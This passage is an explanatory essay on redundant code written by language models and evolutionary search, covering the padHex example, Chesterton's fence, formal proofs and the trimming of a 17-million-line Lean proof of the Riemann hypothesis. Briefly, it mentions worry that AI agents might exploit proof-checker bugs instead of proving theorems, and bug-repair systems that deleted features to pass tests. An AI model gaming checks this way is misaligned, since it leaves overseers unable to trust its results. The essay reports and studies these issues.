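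The deleted functions tended to be longer and have longer names. Watanabe and colleagues used features like these to build a statistical model that predicted deletions. It caught 82.5 percent of the deleted functions, but only about one in twenty of the functions it flagged had actually been deleted. The language model GPT-4o, which read the code itself, caught only 2.6 percent. It predicted that one deleted function would survive because the function had clear names and avoided side effects. Those are signs of a well-written function, but they don't show whether the rest of the program needs it.

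*Unveiling Inefficiencies in LLM-Generated Code* (2025) examined 492 short Python programs and found more than one inefficiency in 33.54 percent of them. However, it counts wrong answers as inefficiencies, as well as wasted work, and the programs came from three small models that are far behind those of 2026.

*LLMs and almost good code*, from Entropic Thoughts, describes one example of surplus code. A programmer asked a leading model for a simple change of about 200 lines. The model's code included a 24-line function that makes a user's text safe to put in a web header by replacing each special character with a percent sign and its hexadecimal (base 16) code, so a space becomes `%20`. A helper, `padHex`, would add a leading zero to any one-digit code. Only control characters such as the tab have one-digit codes, and an earlier line removes all of those, so the helper never adds a zero.

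The programmer checked the idea behind the function and its tests, and accepted the code. An automatic check then rejected it because no test ran the branch that adds the zero, which no test could reach. The programmer's replacement was 15 lines shorter, which cut the whole change by about 8 percent. Not all of the removed lines were redundant, because the replacement uses a standard encoder that also converts some characters the original left alone. The programmer now guesses that leading models make easy code about 10 percent more complicated than necessary, but is extrapolating from one example.

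### Where the surplus comes from

The `padHex` helper is an example of excessive caution. Alvarez Vecino (2026), in *Why LLMs can’t make your code simpler*, also lists code for cases that cannot happen among the typical faults of language models, along with premature optimisation and new functions that duplicate existing ones. Together with the evidence from evolutionary search, this suggests at least four sources:

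| Source | How the code gets there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The model writes what programs of this kind usually contain | A date-formatting function in a project that already has one |
| Caution | The model guards against a case that other code rules out | The `padHex` helper |
| Earlier attempts | An agent changes its approach and leaves part of the old one behind | Two separate fixes for the same bug |
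| Selection by score | A search keeps a version because it scores better | The multiplication by one in NVIDIA's kernel |

Where the code came from affects what is likely to happen when someone deletes it. A reviewer can usually delete an unused duplicate safely. If an agent left two fixes for the same bug, either may be enough alone, so the reviewer can delete one but not both. A guard stays idle only while other code prevents the case it handles. Code that a search selected for speed may look useless but still be worth keeping.

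A reviewer often can't tell from the finished program why a line is there. A model might write `y = y * 1` because it copied a template in which the factor varied, because an earlier version used a different factor, or because the line made the program faster. The reviewer can only tell which from a record of how the program developed.

### Chesterton's fence

Programmers who warn against deleting unfamiliar code often cite a passage from *The Thing* (1929) by the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In it, a reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses to allow this until the first can explain what the fence is for. Chesterton accepts that the fence's purpose may no longer matter, but argues that people can't judge this until they know what the purpose is.

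Chesterton's argument assumes that somebody had a reason to build the fence. He says so: "The gate or fence did not grow there." Building a fence takes work, and people rarely do it by accident.

A line in evolved code may have no purpose. An evolutionary search can insert lines with almost no effort, and a line may survive because it raised the score, because it arrived together with something that did, or because it did no harm and the search kept copying it. Of the 1,394 edits in the GPU study's best DNA program, only 17 remained after the filter for edits worth at least 1 percent. A reviewer who looked for a purpose behind every edit would spend most of the time on edits that have none.

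How much a line's presence shows depends on the rules of the search. Suppose that of 100 random changes, 38 do harm, 60 have no effect and 2 help:

| What the search accepts | Changes accepted | Share that help |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that is not worse | 62 | 3% |
| Only improvements, measured perfectly | 2 | 100% |
| Only improvements, when 5% of the changes with no effect look like improvements | 5 | 40% |

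Even a change that helped when the search accepted it may have become useless since then, because later changes can take over its job.

Code from a language model can follow a pattern that people had a good reason to use, even when the program at hand doesn't need it. The model learned zero-padding from programs where it had a purpose. Without padding, a tab followed by the letter A would become `%9A`, which a decoder reads as one character with the code 9A. That can't happen here because the earlier line removes tabs, but it could if somebody changed that line to let them through. Knowing why people write a pattern therefore helps a reviewer see what kind of change would make the program need it, but doesn't show that the program needs it now. The programmer's replacement avoids the problem because a standard encoder always writes two digits.

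When nobody intended the code, a reviewer can remove it and test what changes (an ablation) instead of asking Chesterton's question of why it is there. The result covers only the conditions the reviewer tries. The lung simulation lost boundary checks that its programmers had written for good reason because it wasn't tested under the conditions where they mattered.

### Is a model's comment evidence?

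A comment can make different kinds of claims. "Adds a leading zero to one-digit codes" describes what `padHex` does, and anyone can confirm it by running the function. "Needed for control characters" gives a purpose that is correct in general but doesn't apply in this program. "Kept because it is 2 percent faster" is a claim about the program's history, which a reader can't confirm from the code.

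A person's comment may record a decision that the person remembers making. A model that adds a line because similar programs contain it can add the usual explanation for the same reason. If the model writes the comment before a search tests the program, the comment can't record why the search later kept the line. A coding agent may have measured the line's effect and described it accurately, but then the evidence is the measurement, which a reviewer can look up in the agent's log.

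Comments are still useful as hypotheses when they are specific enough to test. The comment in LLVM's sorting library says that two numbers must already be in order, so a reviewer knows which inputs to try. A comment that only says "for robustness" is too vague to test.

### Whether to read the code at all

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis and blogs as antirez, argued in July 2026 that many programmers would achieve more if they stopped reading generated code. He writes that nobody can properly review 5,000 lines a day, and that models are already good at individual functions but weaker at overall design. He recommends asking the model how a part works, judging whether the design is right, and using the time saved for testing and new ideas. He would also keep a document that explains each data structure in plain language.

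Sanfilippo still reads all the generated code he contributes to Redis, out of respect for users who edit the files by hand, but he considers this mostly pointless. He expects the latest models to find many more errors in his current work than he will. He is less sure about young programmers, who may lack the experience to form a mental model of a program. He thinks they should learn by writing small programs of their own, such as an interpreter or a database.

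Alvarez Vecino, who works at the AI company Answer.AI, starts from an essay by the computer scientist Peter Naur. Naur held that a program is a theory in the minds of the people who build it. The theory covers how the program relates to the real problem, what constraints shaped it, and which changes would suit it. He saw code and documents as incomplete products of that theory. On this view, Sanfilippo's design document would help but could not replace its author's understanding.

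Alvarez Vecino illustrates this with his company's billing system. The first plan used subscriptions managed by the payment company Stripe. After days of discussion, the team replaced them with about 300 lines of code that charge a customer's saved card. At launch, the team discovered that Indian cards do not allow the automatic charges this code relied on. Stripe's subscriptions had handled this by arranging each payment a day early, so that the bank could notify the customer. A language model proposed going back to subscriptions, but the team chose to make Indian customers add credit by hand, because it valued a simple system more than those customers' convenience. A company with more Indian customers might reasonably choose the opposite, and a reviewer could not tell from the code which choice was right.

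The story supports Naur's view, but it also shows the limits of a good theory. The team had thought hard about its design but still removed something while unaware of one of its uses, and discovered the problem when customers tried to pay.

Sanfilippo and Alvarez Vecino agree that people should understand the ideas in their software, but differ on how much of that understanding people can get from a model's explanation and a set of tests. The cases of redundant-looking code give each of them some support. Close reading would not have revealed why the extra data in the swaptions program saved energy, and programmers who read the standard routine for sorting three numbers overlooked its unnecessary move for years. But testing alone missed the lung simulation's crash, and it could not show whether the deleted synchronisation call was safe. A reviewer who had read the boundary checks and NVIDIA's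 guide would have known to test the edge of a larger grid in the first case and to be suspicious of the deletion in the second.

Reading the code is valuable partly because it suggests what to test. It can also explain a problem that an automatic check has found, as it did with `padHex`, even though the programmer had missed that problem on first reading. Sanfilippo's advice suits software whose correct behaviour is easy to state and test. It is riskier when a fault depends on timing or on an input that nobody thought to try.

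### What a formal proof covers

A test covers one input at a time, while a formal proof can cover all of them. Someone first states a property precisely, such as "for every input, this program never reads outside its own memory". The proof is a series of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a program called a proof checker verifies every step.

A reviewer can check whether a property can still be proved after a line is removed. If it can, the line is not needed for that property on any input. An attempt to prove that the shortened lung simulation was safe on a grid of any size would have failed at the grid's edge, without anyone having to run a large grid.

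Until recently, proving a program correct took too much work for most projects. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) cites seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved it correct. They spent about ten times as long on the proof as on designing and writing the kernel, and the proof was more than twenty times the length of the code.

Language models have greatly reduced the work needed to produce such proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 places where the libraries are entered by fuzz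 tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. For every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the proofs show that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a condition that the programmer has said must hold). The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

These are strong safety guarantees, but they don't ensure that the program produces the right answer. A program that ignores its input and exits immediately would satisfy all of them. An optimiser that had to preserve only these properties could delete all of the library's intended functionality, much as early bug-repair systems deleted features to pass their tests. The guarantees also don't cover secrets left in memory. If the compiler removed a line that clears a password, the program would still exit without crashing.

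The listed properties don't include running time either. Specifications usually leave it out because a proof about time would need an accurate model of the processor's caches, branch predictor and scheduler, and manufacturers publish only part of the information needed to build one. A reviewer could prove that NVIDIA's kernel gives the same result without its multiplications by one, remove them, and end up with a slower kernel.

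In *Automatic Checking of Compiler Correctness with E-Graphs* (2026), MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala recommends building fast programs step by step with rewrite rules that have already been proved correct. This leaves a record of where each part of the code came from. One such rule might replace `y` with `y * 1`. If a search inserted a multiplication this way, the record would show that it doesn't change the result. A reviewer would still need to time the program to find out whether the multiplication makes it faster.

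### A proof of 17 million lines

Machine-written mathematical proofs can also contain surplus code. In Lean, a programming language that includes a proof checker, a mathematician writes a theorem and its proof as code. A part of the proof is needed if the checker won't accept the proof of the theorem without it. This definition is unusually clear because nobody needs the proof to give outputs or run at a certain speed.

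The most famous example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of primes. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof he had found with Claude, which filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical writing ran to more than 250,000 pages. Other machine-written proofs have been similarly long. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a Lean proof of that theorem in which Claude wrote 13 million lines in 11 days.

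The Riemann proof was certified a day after its release, long before anyone could have read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that they confirmed:

1. The Lean statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checkers accept the proof.

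The criteria come from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which warns people to run such tests before they trust Lean code written by an AI. Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. He wrote con-leche, a checker with its own proof that it can't accept a false theorem, and it accepted the Riemann proof.

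The mathematical community could therefore rely on the result without knowing why any particular line was there. Langley explains that once the statement is correct, it matters only that a proof exists. He adds that a proof's contents can still matter in practice, because people may have to adapt the proof when the program it describes changes, and because a very complicated proof can use up the checker's memory.

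Somebody still has to read the statement, and it can contain details that look unimportant. Alpöge's proof also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and makes a claim about their zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that the word "strictly" is needed, because some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, for which the claim is false. A checker would reject any attempt to prove the version without "strictly", but it would accept a proof of a statement that is true but useless, such as a claim about every number that is both greater than 1 and less than 0.

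### How 17 million lines became 76,000

*刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that only one of the proof's original files contained comments. Volunteers immediately tried to shorten the proof. Their project, rh-trim, used automatic tools to remove everything the final theorem did not refer to, much as a compiler removes dead code. This could cut only about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. One possible reason is that Lean uses some code only while constructing a proof. That code leaves no trace in the finished proof, but the proof will not compile without it.

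Looking for unused files would not have helped either. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that every file except the main one is imported by at least one other file. *News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) reports that the wider Lean community had more success, reducing the proof from 17.5 to 13.7 million lines.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a far shorter proof, which they had also produced with Claude:

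| Version | Lines | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Original | About 17.4 million | 175,187 |
| After community trimming | 13.7 million | |
| Readable edition | About 300,000, or 478,000 with comments and blank lines | 801 |
| Compact edition | About 76,000, or 113,000 with comments and blank lines | 792 |

The compact edition has less than 0.5% as many lines as the original. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, and that an ordinary 12-core computer can build the compact edition in one to two hours. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that both editions prove the same five theorems, identically stated, and that six checkers accept the compact one.

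Sernau said he couldn't reveal much about the method, but Jay quotes his outline. He replaced definitions with their full contents to get one long, flat proof, simplified it, and then packed the result into definitions again. This let him simplify across file boundaries. For example, one file might turn `a + b` into `b + a`, and another file, much later, might turn it back. Other code uses both steps, so neither is dead. In the flat proof they may end up next to each other, and then both can be removed. They are like the earlier pair of edits that add 1 to a position and then subtract it.

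Other parts needed completely new arguments. One of these made everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a separate problem in number theory, unnecessary. For example, one can prove that 1,234 × 5,678 is even by multiplying the numbers and checking the last digit. Removing dead code would not shorten this proof, because every step of the multiplication contributes to the conclusion. A new argument can avoid the multiplication entirely, since 1,234 is even and any multiple of an even number is even.

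Nearly all of the original proof was therefore needed for that proof to work, although a different proof of the theorem could omit nearly all of it. Ablation can't reveal this, because it only tests whether the existing proof still works when a part is removed. Delta debugging has the same weakness.

Work on shortening the readable edition soon stalled. Dehaye counted more than 2,000 further changes by the morning of 27 November, but the proof was still about 480,000 lines long, and the number of definitions and theorems that the main result depends on had fallen by only 1.5 percent. He describes this as a local minimum, meaning that only a bigger change would help. The compact edition shows that a much shorter proof was possible.

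Shortening the proof did not immediately make it understandable. When Jay's article appeared, no mathematician had read the whole new version. Rubinstein wrote a guide to the original proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide's second version, from 22 November, is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it fully proves. This explanatory work is essential for mathematicians, who want to know why the theorem is true, but not for someone who only needs to know that a library will not crash.

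### Keeping evidence for each part

Most programs have no complete specification, and a reviewer has to rely on experiments. The results are much more useful if somebody writes them down next to the code. For `padHex`, a useful note would be:

```
padHex adds a leading zero to one-digit codes.
Removed alone: no output changes, because isPrintable
    has already removed every character with such a code.
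Removed together with isPrintable: a tab followed by "A"
    becomes %9A. It should be %09A.
```

The next programmer can learn from this note when the helper can be removed, which a comment like "for robustness" doesn't explain. The note also records what happens when both parts are removed. For a line that affects speed, the note should include the size of the gain, the test inputs, the processor and the compiler version. The program should be timed with and without the line, using several memory layouts.

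A search can also keep records of its failures. In *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting*, Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh (2026) used a language model and evolutionary search to translate parts of a particle-physics simulator for GPUs. When a candidate failed, the system stored the assumption behind it, the evidence from the check, and a restriction on later candidates. With this feedback, 90 percent of candidates passed the required correctness checks, compared with 55 percent without it. The experiment covered only two functions, but such records could also help reviewers. If a candidate without a certain synchronisation call has already failed a safety test, a reviewer can see from the record why the call is there.

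Some of the tests should use inputs and machines that the search never used. Reading the code helps in choosing them. A boundary check suggests testing larger grids, a comparison suggests testing ties, and a loop over an array suggests testing an empty one. These tests lose much of their value if somebody feeds their results back into the search, because it can then adapt to them as it did to the original tests. A coverage tool, like the one that found the idle branch in `padHex`, can list the lines that no test runs. Such a line may be surplus, or the tests may lack the input that needs it, so the list is a better guide to which tests are missing than to which lines can be deleted.

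A new compiler or processor makes some of this evidence out of date. For example, deleting the synchronisation call in the DNA program helped on one GPU but not on another. If speed is the only reason for keeping a strange-looking line, the team should repeat the ablation whenever the compiler or processor changes, and delete the line if the gain has disappeared. A proof about a program's source code usually still holds under a new compiler that follows the language's rules. Proofs about compiled code, like those for the 123 libraries, apply only to the machine instructions they describe, so someone has to redo them whenever a new compiler produces different instructions.
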